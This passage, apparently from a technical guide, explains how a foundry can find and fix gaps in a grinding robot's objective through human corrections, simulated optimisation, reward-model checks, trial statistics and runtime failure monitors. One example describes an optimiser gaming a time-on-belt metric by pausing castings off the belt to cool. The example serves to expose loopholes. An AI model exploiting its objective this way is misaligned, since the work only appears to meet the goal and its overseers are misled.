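Here k is the number of separate directions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight on effort. If someone pushes with a strength of 10 when 9.9 would have been enough, the difference in brackets is about 2. If 2 would have been enough, the difference is 96 and β is about 48 times lower. In the second case, most of the push was either clumsy or meant to change something the robot has no feature for.

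In a further study, 12 people corrected a robot that learned less from a push when β was low. When the feature they wanted to correct was missing, this robot ended up closer to the right motion than one that learned fully from every push. When the feature was present, the two robots did not differ significantly. Participants noticed less unintended learning in the robot that used β, but did not rate it as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because learning less from a puzzling correction prevents unintended learning but doesn't reveal what the person meant. The foundry should log such corrections and ask the grinder about them.

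### Teaching the missing feature

Once the grinder has said what is missing, the engineer may still have no formula for it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, have the person teach the feature directly. To teach distance from a laptop, the person starts with the arm above it and moves the arm away. This recording is called a feature trace, and the feature should fall steadily along it. A neural network, φ, learns to give each situation a value between 0 and 1 so that earlier points on a trace usually score higher than later ones:

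P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Every pair of points on a trace is a training example, so a trace of 39 points, the average in the study, provides 741 examples. In three tasks with one feature missing, the robot came closer to the true reward by learning from feature traces than from the same number of full demonstrations. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator with ten traces each. Their features were much closer in quality to those taught by the researchers than to untrained ones.

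All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues also expect that abstract qualities such as comfort, and abrupt ones such as hard limits, will be difficult to teach this way. In the later *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), people can teach all the features before giving any demonstrations. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds traces that people make by moving objects in the scene.

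The grinder can't easily guide an arm from "burned" to "not burned", but she could arrange scrap fittings in a row from most to least burned. The engineer could then train a network to learn a new feature from the sensor logs for those fittings. This would work only if a sensor had recorded something that changes along the row. The engineer should test the feature on corrections the grinder makes afterwards, because a flexible network can find some pattern that fits the earlier ones.

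### Optimising the objective on purpose

Next, the engineer lets an optimiser exploit the objective in simulation, where it can't hurt anyone. The engineer runs it for a long time from many starting points, then picks out the motions that score well on the objective but differ most from the grinder's recordings. The grinder and the production manager watch these, and the robot tries the safe ones on scrap.

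Suppose the optimiser finds that the robot can press with 28 newtons until the metal nears 180 °C, hold the casting in the air until it cools, and then start again. Each casting spends only two minutes on the belt but takes fifteen minutes to finish. The motion stays within every limit in the foundry's objective, and the casting passes every acceptance test. The production manager sees at once that the objective should penalise total time instead of time on the belt. The foundry couldn't have found this gap from the recordings, because the grinder never stands waiting for a casting to cool.

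This search can exploit only what the simulation contains. If the simulated infrared camera always gives the true temperature, the search won't reveal that the casting can hide a hot spot from the real camera.

When a learned reward model scores the robot's work, the engineer can test it before training. Luo and colleagues propose this check:

1. Run the starting policy and label each attempt as a success, the particular failure that worries you, or another failure.
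2. Score every attempt with the reward model.
3. Compare the average score of the worrying failure with the average score of the attempts it could replace.

If the worrying failure scores higher than the average attempt, training will probably make it more common. In the drawer task, attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, and training in simulation raised their frequency from 14% to 25%. In another task, where the robot had to stack a particular cube, the check predicted that stacking the wrong cube would become more common in one of three arrangements. The share of wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

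The check predicted correctly in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions came before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A foundry that planned to train its robot on a camera's scores could label 200 fittings by hand and see whether burned ones score above average. But this would work only if the foundry had already thought of burning as a possible fault and the starting policy burned a few fittings.

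*Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) automates part of this audit for robots that choose among actions by generating a video of each one's predicted result. One model scores the videos. A second model, trained on separate data that includes real outcomes, estimates the risk that a score is too high. The foundry could similarly train a model to predict when the camera's score for a fitting will be higher than full measurements justify. The foundry would need to keep those measurements out of the scoring model's training data.

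### Caution where nobody tested the objective

Even after these tests, the robot will meet situations the engineer never considered. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that the robot treat its written objective as evidence about what the designer wanted, and not as the definition. They assume that designers tend to write objectives that work well where they test them. In terms of cost:

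P(written weights, given true weights) is proportional to exp(−β × true cost of the behaviour the written weights produce in the test conditions)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives. If two possible sets of true weights would have led to the same behaviour in every test, the robot can't infer from the tests which set the designer meant.

Suppose none of the castings used in testing had a drilled hole, so the engineer gave no weight to metal lost at a hole's rim. A new casting has a hole. The robot can grind across it in 2 minutes, removing 2 tenths of a millimetre from the rim, or go round it in 3 minutes. The penalty for time is 0.5 per minute, as before, and the robot calculates with three possible weights for metal lost at the rim.

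| Weight per tenth of a millimetre lost at the rim | Cost of grinding across | Cost of going round |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as written | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 11 | 1.5 |

A robot that took its objective literally would grind across the hole, but a cautious robot compares the worst cases, 11 and 1.5, and goes around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where the designer had thought about dirt and grass but not lava. A robot using their method reliably avoided the lava in the simple versions, and also avoided it when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted everything into the known types of terrain, because the method then relied on behaviour planned from the classifier's labels instead of the raw readings. A robot that followed its objective literally also did worse with the classifier, which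 could misclassify lava as the target. The foundry's vision system should therefore be able to report that a surface matches none of its categories.

The drawback is that the robot avoids everything new, including things that are harmless or useful. It would steer around a stamped part number as carefully as a hole, and waste a minute on every fitting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to solving this problem. Their method also works only if the robot's list of possible objectives includes something close to the true one. If none of those objectives treats a hole differently from a flat face, the robot has no reason to be cautious around holes.

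### Whether the recordings are enough

The engineer also needs to know whether more demonstrations would change the robot's behaviour for the better. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much worse the robot's policy could be than the best possible one:

1. Draw many sets of weights that fit the demonstrations, with likelier sets drawn more often.
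2. For each set, calculate how far the robot's policy falls short of the best policy under those weights.
3. Sort the shortfalls from smallest to largest and read off a value near the top.

With 1,000 sets of weights, the 950th smallest shortfall estimates the level that 95% of shortfalls stay below. Brown and Niekum's formula uses the 961st instead, which gives 95% confidence of not underestimating that level.

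In tests on 200 random navigation tasks, the limit on the shortfall fell on average from 0.94 after one demonstration to 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine, and it held in about 98% of cases. An older method would need 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee what this one established with one. The new method needs fewer because it concentrates on weights that are plausible given the demonstrations, whereas the older method allows for very unlikely ones.

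The bound can also rank policies. Given one demonstration of safe driving, it correctly ranked a safe driver above one that ignored other cars, and ranked last a driver that tried to hit them. A simpler method, which compared how often each feature occurred, ranked the safe driver last. It did so because the demonstrator had changed lanes at random while the safe driver stayed on the right, and this difference outweighed the collisions.

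Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use such a bound to decide when the expert can stop. They express the shortfall as a share of the difference between a random policy and the best one:

shortfall = (robot's cost − lowest possible cost) / (random policy's cost − lowest possible cost)

The robot stops requesting demonstrations when it estimates with 95% confidence that the shortfall is below a chosen threshold. In a study with 11 people and two simulated tasks, this rule required demonstrations from 22% and 25% of the possible situations, while two other stopping rules required between 45% and 69%. People rated the robot's final behaviour slightly higher with this rule, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

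Another rule, to stop when new demonstrations no longer changed the policy, was much less accurate in simulation. Several similar demonstrations in a row can leave the policy unchanged without showing that it is good. Ten ordinary fittings from the grinder might have this effect. The robot needed about 13% fewer demonstrations when it asked for them in the situations where its possible shortfall was largest. *Robots That Know What to Ask* looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

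A threshold based on a random policy can be too easy to meet in grinding. Suppose the best possible cost is 2, the robot's is 5, and random movements at the belt would cost 50. The robot's shortfall is 3 out of the 48 between random and best, or about 6%. That meets even the strictest threshold Trinh and colleagues tested, 10%, although the robot's cost is two and a half times the best. They also offer a version that measures improvement over an existing policy, which the foundry could use to compare the robot with a replay of the grinder's recorded motion.

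Both methods depend on how reliable the demonstrator is assumed to be. In one of Brown and Niekum's tests, the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. When the algorithm assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator, its bound was often too low. Trinh and colleagues found that their method wrongly classified the demonstrations as sufficient less than 5% of the time until about 20% of them were poor.

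A more serious weakness is that both methods assume the robot has the right features. If temperature is missing, none of the weights the algorithm considers will account for it, and more recordings will reduce the calculated shortfall even though the robot is burning castings. The engineer should look for missing features before relying on either bound.

### Asking people how the robot could fail

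For a failure-mode review, the foundry brings together the grinder, an inspector, a maintenance worker, a safety engineer and someone who had no part in writing the objective. They use their knowledge of the work to imagine how each step could go wrong, then ask whether the objective would count the result as bad and who would notice.

| What could go wrong | Would the objective count it as bad? | Who would notice? | Possible change |
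|---|---|---|---|
| Someone fits a coarser belt | Only where the roughness gauge measures | Perhaps the inspector | Robot reads a code on the belt before starting |
| The power fails halfway and the robot starts again | Yes, but too late to save the edge | The scanner, after grinding | Set the casting aside after any interruption |
| A new alloy burns at 160 °C | No | Nobody, until someone cuts up a part | Stop if the alloy isn't on the approved list |
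| An operator tightens the gripper after a dropped casting, and it bends the next one | Only if the bend exceeds 0.3 mm | Perhaps the operator who fits the part later | Lock the gripper setting |

Many plants score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. This can hide serious risks. A fatal accident scored 10 × 2 × 5 gets the same total as a cosmetic fault scored 4 × 5 × 5. The foundry should first deal with anything that could injure someone, whatever its total.

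*Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025) proposes that people and robots work together to challenge the assumptions behind a shared task. At the foundry, people could suggest awkward situations and test the policy on them in simulation. For a policy that uses camera images, *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses an image-editing model to change things like the lighting, the background or the position of objects. It then predicts which changes would make the policy perform worse, without running the robot in those conditions. Edited images can't show how the policy would respond to a glazed belt that looks normal.

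The review will miss anything nobody in the room thinks of, including whatever all the grinders have stopped noticing. Some of these gaps can show up only with real castings on a real belt.

### How much a clean trial proves

The physical trial should give the robot more freedom in stages:

1. With the belt off, the robot goes through its motions while the engineer triggers every rule for stopping or asking, for example by covering the temperature sensor.
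2. Behind closed guards, it grinds scrap, starting with the grinder's own settings. The scrap includes wet castings, castings with cavities and some ground on worn belts.
3. It grinds castings meant for customers. The inspector measures every part, and the laboratory cuts up a sample.
4. It works one shift in ordinary production, with the grinder nearby.

Suppose the robot grinds 300 fittings in the third stage and none is bad. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n good fittings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%. That rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 fittings. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

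| Fittings without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that spoils 1% of its fittings therefore has about a 5% chance of getting through the trial without a fault. At 1,000 fittings a week, it would spoil about ten. One failure in the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future work. If the 300 fittings came from ten batches of metal, and a bad batch would spoil every fitting in it, the foundry has in effect run only ten trials. The failure rate could then be as high as 26%. The difficult castings from the second stage don't count towards the 300, because they are harder than normal work. If the engineer changes the objective after 150 fittings, the count has to start again, because those fittings tested a different objective.

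The result also depends on how reliable the inspection is. If the inspector catches only 80% of bad fittings, finding none in 300 still allows a failure rate as high as about 1.25%. Heat damage is harder to rule out because the laboratory has to destroy a part to find it. If it cuts up 30 fittings and finds no damage, up to 9.5% of the robot's output could still be damaged. The foundry can reduce this uncertainty by cutting up the parts that got hottest, or by finding a test that leaves the part intact.

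No practical trial can show that serious injuries are rare enough, because demonstrating a rate below one in a million cycles would take about three million cycles without an injury. The foundry has to rely on guards and an independent safety system to keep injuries that rare, and on monitoring in production to catch faults too rare to appear in 300 fittings.

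## Finding gaps while the robot is in production

Suppose the foundry's robot now grinds 1,000 fittings a day, and one in 200 is affected by a gap in the objective. The 300-fitting trial had a 22% chance of including no such fittings, but production now includes about five a day. The foundry has to find those five among the other 995 and distinguish gaps from ordinary trouble such as a worn belt. All the foundry's figures are illustrative.

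### What to watch

Each sign below can come from a gap, a worn tool or a faulty sensor, so the pattern matters more than the sign itself.

| Sign | Suggests a gap if | Suggests a worn tool or faulty sensor if |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar sensor readings | They come with one kind of casting | They affect every casting, or began after maintenance |
| Several models, trained on different recordings, propose different forces | They disagree about one shape or alloy | They disagree more as the belt ages or the camera gets dirty |
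| A process variable leaves the range the grinder demonstrated | The robot chose the value because the objective favours it | The command was normal but the reading was not |
| Rework rises | The rejected fittings score well on the objective | The scores got worse too, and a new belt cures it |
| Operators adjust the robot or switch it off | Several people make the same change on the same parts | They do it only when the belt is old |

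The last sign, an operator overriding the robot, is easy to miss because people seldom report it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She connects this with the value people place on their own skill, so an override doesn't always mean the machine is working badly. The foundry should log each override with the part and the age of the belt, and ask the operator about it while keeping the agreed promise not to use recordings for discipline.

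A controller can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Bainbridge warned that the problem may then go unnoticed until nobody can control it. At the foundry, a robot that holds its force steady will grind for longer as the belt wears, and the fittings will look fine until the metal overheats. The engineer should track how many seconds the robot takes to remove a tenth of a millimetre, as well as checking the finished part.

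Some faults barely show in the robot's signals. Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, tested a monitor on a robot that polished aluminium castings. The monitor learned to compress and rebuild the force, position and velocity signals from normal runs, and treated large errors in the rebuilt signals as abnormal. The researchers staged five faults. The table gives the chance that a faulty stretch of work scored as more abnormal than a normal stretch, so 50% is no better than guessing.

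| Staged fault | Chance of scoring as more abnormal |
|---|---|
| Someone pushes the arm | 93% |
| Rigid obstacle, standing in for a defect | 71% |
| Part displaced by less than 3 cm | 37% |
| Different surface roughness | 27% |
| Wrong grade of sandpaper | 14% |

Polishing with the wrong sandpaper usually looked more normal than fault-free polishing. Grambow and colleagues explain that force varies a lot in ordinary polishing and that these faults changed it very little. They also found across their tasks that the signal that raised an alarm often didn't indicate the cause. For example, a displaced part could show up in signals unrelated to position.

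The engineer can separate the causes by installing a new belt, checking the temperature sensor against a reference, and grinding another casting of the same kind. If the fitting still comes out bad and the objective still scores it well, the objective has a gap. If the new belt fixes the fault, the objective may still lack a rule about when to change belts.

### Setting the false-alarm rate

A runtime monitor scores the robot's behaviour as it works and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from past good runs. In its simplest form:

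1. Run the robot on n castings that turn out well, and note the highest score in each run.
2. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and use the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 99 good runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new good run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold. With only ten good runs, the lowest rate this rule can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

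A fixed threshold is crude because scores normally rise and fall during a task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold that changes over time. At each moment, it equals the average score of past good runs plus a margin. The margin is wide enough that a new good run has a probability of at least 1 − α of staying below the threshold throughout.

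This guarantee holds only if the new good runs come from the same conditions as the old ones. A different belt supplier, a knocked camera or a revised policy can invalidate it. It also covers only false alarms, not how many failures the monitor will catch.

Xu and colleagues tested the monitors under changed conditions. Their robot folded a red towel and wiped up a spill, and they then crumpled the towel, added a spatula or used a cloth in a new colour. With the original thresholds, most of the monitors got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Some of the flags may have been fair, since many of the successful runs were slow or jerky. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions allow for the change, but the foundry would have to collect such runs for each new alloy or belt.

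Another approach is to vary the conditions before setting the threshold. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the runs they used for training and calibration. On one real robot policy, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right, from 0.41 to 0.54. That is still below the 0.73 that labelling every run a failure would have scored.

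### What recent monitors achieve

Recent monitors differ mainly in the evidence they use. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its proposed actions are also uncertain. The monitor measures uncertainty by how scattered the proposed actions are, not simply by how far apart they are. A robot that proposes many different paths round a raised boss is therefore more uncertain than one that proposes two clear plans, going left or going right.

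*SAFE* (Gu, Ju et al., 2025) trains a small detector to read the internal signals of a general robot model. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing et al., 2026) predicts the result of the robot's next action and estimates its risk before the robot acts. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan et al., 2026), from Siemens, uses cameras to track which stage of the job the robot has reached and whether it has failed.

Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of two shares: failures caught and good runs left alone. Guessing gives 50%.

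| Monitor | Tasks | Detection | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | Three simulated and two real, including folding a rope | 91% of failures caught, 35% of good runs wrongly flagged | First alarm 30% of the way through the longest run |
| Xu and colleagues | Folding a towel and wiping a spill, both real | Balanced accuracy about 74% with the best scores | Before a successful run would normally end |
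| Gu and colleagues | Simulated tasks absent from the detector's training | 78% chance of scoring a failed run above a successful one | Often early in the run |
| Liu and colleagues | Four simulated test settings | Balanced accuracy 80% | First alarm 40% of the way through a failed run, counting a miss as 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | Folding cloth, stacking plates and picking cubes, all real | Balanced accuracy 71%, 90% and 80% | About 14 milliseconds of extra computing per proposed action |
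| Ajith and colleagues | Packing reels with two real arms | 15 of 18 failures caught, no false recovery triggers in 40 trials | 180–200 milliseconds per check |

Ajith and colleagues' trial is the closest to factory use because the robot acted on the monitor's alarms. It recovered from 13 of the 15 failures the monitor caught and finished 35 of the 40 trials. The monitor had no false triggers in those 40 trials, but that is still compatible with a false-trigger rate of up to 7% per trial.

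*EgoOddball*, an audit published in November 2026 by Li, Fan and colleagues, gives good reason to doubt many of the accuracy figures. They point out that test runs usually end as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue to the time limit, so a run that is still going late on is probably a failure. They replaced the monitor with a clock that had no sensors and tried it on Römer and colleagues' recordings. The clock's balanced accuracy equalled or beat the monitor's on four of the five tasks. When the robot had to push a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 97% and the monitor 71%.

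The clock raised its alarms late and never did significantly better than the monitor on a measure that rewards early alarms. But the monitor's early warnings were weak too. Among runs still going a quarter of the way through the longest run, its balanced accuracy was 53% to 67% on the four tasks with enough data. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown useful early warning of failures or a benefit from acting on it. Ajith and colleagues report encouraging recoveries, but no trials of the same system without the monitor.

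The foundry should therefore compare any monitor it buys with a simple timer. A timer costs almost nothing and would catch a glazed belt that keeps rubbing without removing the seam, but it would miss a fitting that the robot burned while finishing the job in the normal time.

### Confidently wrong on a familiar part

Suppose the objective allows scratches on one face of the fitting, and the customer stops painting that face. The robot scratches it exactly as it did last month, but each fitting is now scrap. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar readings or uncertain actions won't detect the problem, because the castings and sensor readings are the same as before and the models, which all learned from the same recordings, all output the same force.

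A monitor may miss a change in the scene. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that common methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs check whether an input produces unusual internal features or an unconfident prediction, not whether it comes from a different distribution than the training data. If the model never learned a feature that separates two alloys, the monitor won't be able to tell them apart, even with a stricter threshold.

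Robots can also fail while acting consistently. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) separates these failures, in which the robot makes no progress, from erratic ones, in which it keeps changing its plan. He uses a separate monitor for each type. The monitor for consistent failures uses a vision-language model to check whether video of the robot shows progress. Together, the two monitors caught more than 97% of failures in his tests. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) found a similar split. One of their signals worked best on jerky movements, and the other on robots that retried an action endlessly or fell back on a default action that didn't suit the scene.

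A progress monitor helps only if the camera can see what counts as progress, so it wouldn't catch heat damage under the surface. The foundry needs some checks that don't depend on an alarm. If the inspector fully measures 20 random fittings a day and five in 1,000 have the fault, the sample will include a faulty one about every ten days on average. The chance of finding at least one within 30 days is 95%. A change like the unpainted face affects every fitting, so the first sample would reveal it if someone has told the inspector about the new order.

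### How many alarms are real

A monitor that catches 80% of the day's five affected fittings finds four. If it also flags 5% of the other 995, it raises about 50 false alarms. The foundry then gets about 54 alarms a day, of which four, or 7%, are real. Checking them at five minutes each takes four and a half hours a day, and after a week of mostly false alarms, the person doing it may stop looking carefully.

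A second check on each alarm changes this a great deal, as long as it makes different mistakes from the first. The second row of the table assumes a check that confirms 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones. The third row assumes a check that uses the same sensor as the first and so confirms 60% of the false ones.

| Arrangement | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
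|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| With an independent second check | 3.6 | 5 | 42% |
| With a second check that shares its errors | 3.6 | 30 | 11% |
| Alarm if either of two independent monitors reacts | 4.8 | 97 | 5% |

The independent check reduces the work to about 43 minutes a day but misses two more affected fittings in a five-day week. The check could be a second scan of the edge or, if the first monitor uses cameras, a look at the temperature log. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes an automatic version in which a vision-language model reviews each anomaly and discards the harmless ones.

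Römer and colleagues' results show the same trade-off on robots. When their monitor required both signals to raise an alarm, it caught 91% of failures and wrongly flagged 35% of good runs. When either signal was enough, it caught all the failures but wrongly flagged 95% of good runs. Even the stricter version would raise about 350 false alarms a day at the foundry. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers deliberately changed the conditions in many of their test runs. Still, it shows why a monitor that looks good when half the runs fail can be useless when one in 200 does.

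The better arrangement depends on how serious a missed failure would be. Römer and colleagues suggest the more sensitive version where a failure could endanger people or damage something expensive. The foundry could use that version for a fitting that carries a critical load and require both signals for a bracket.

### From an alarm to a revised objective

An alarm shows that something may be wrong but, as Agia says of monitoring in general, it doesn't explain why. He proposes tracing a robot's failures back to the demonstrations that influenced them most. That can expose a bad recording, but a gap in the objective also needs a human decision. The foundry could work through it in this order:

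1. **Stop.** If the robot is behaving erratically, it lifts the casting off the belt at once. If only the quality is in doubt, it can finish the fitting and set it aside. The inspector also holds back the fittings ground since the last good check.
2. **Question.** The engineer shows the grinder the fitting, the film and the sensor log on the same day, and asks what she would have done.
3. **Review.** The engineer, the grinder and the inspector score the fitting under the objective and decide whether the fault lies there or in perception, control or training. They also search the logs for similar fittings that raised no alarm.
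4. **Revision.** The engineer changes one entry, and its owner approves the change. The document gets a new version number, and the old version stays available in case the foundry has to go back to it.

A fix for one part can make the robot worse at another. Suppose the foundry takes on a second fitting whose edge is only 0.5 mm thick, compared with 2 mm on the first, and the robot grinds too much off it. The engineer raises the weight on edge loss from 1 to 4 per tenth of a millimetre, which protects the new fitting. But the weight also applies to the old fitting, where any value above about 3.75 makes the robot switch from the careful pass to the slow pass. Each old fitting then takes twice as long for almost no benefit.

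A better feature, the percentage of the edge's thickness lost, solves both problems. Losing a tenth of a millimetre removes 5% of the old fitting's edge but 20% of the new one's. If the objective adds a penalty of 1 for every 5% lost, the weight per tenth of a millimetre stays at 1 for the old fitting and becomes 4 for the new one.

To catch such side effects, the engineer should keep a library of recordings, comparisons and measured parts for every product. Before releasing a revision, the engineer runs the old and new objectives on all of them and lists every case where the robot's choice changes. Someone has to explain each change on a part the revision wasn't meant to affect. The robot then repeats the relevant trials on scrap, and the engineer resets the monitor's thresholds from new good runs, because the revision has changed what normal work looks like.

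In the meantime, somebody has to grind the affected fittings by hand, so the foundry must still employ a person who can.

### Losing the people who notice

Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the easy parts of a job and can make the remaining parts harder. An operator who only watches a machine gets no practice, so their physical skills fade, particularly fine control and timing. Their knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. The first people to supervise an automated process can draw on years of manual work, but their successors will not have that experience.

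Watching the robot isn't a good substitute for doing the work. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. At the foundry, only one in every 200 fittings an observer saw would be affected.

Her paper relies more on argument than on measurement. It cites research in which experienced operators adjusted a process smoothly while inexperienced ones overshot and corrected repeatedly. That comparison shows the value of skill, but it doesn't follow the same people after automation, so it can't show how fast a grinder would lose her skill. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and found that the original problems remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. In *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce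 Problem*, published in the trade magazine Automation World, Zitz (2026) expects demand to move from operators to skilled technicians, trainers and automation specialists. If every plant has stopped training grinders, a plant that lacks them can't solve the problem by hiring.

Bainbridge's main remedy is a short period of hands-on control in every shift, with simulators where that isn't possible. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody knows about, so she advises using it to teach general strategies. The drag of a casting would also be hard to simulate, so the foundry should use real castings. Grinding 20 fittings by hand, at three minutes each, would take each grinder an hour per shift. The foundry would also get new recordings made with its current belts and alloys. New staff could work beside an experienced grinder for some months before they supervise a robot.

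The foundry can measure whether this is enough. Twice a year, the inspector could mix known bad fittings into a batch and count how many each person finds. Bainbridge warns against making the machine fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. So the inspector should tell everyone that the bad fittings are part of a test and didn't come from the robot.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies for problems with automation. They argue that training, procedures and design can also make a problem worse. Bainbridge notes that managers ask operators to keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator could just as easily tick a box marked "edge checked" without checking the edge. Ranking five fittings from the smoothest edge to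 the roughest would be harder to do without touching them.
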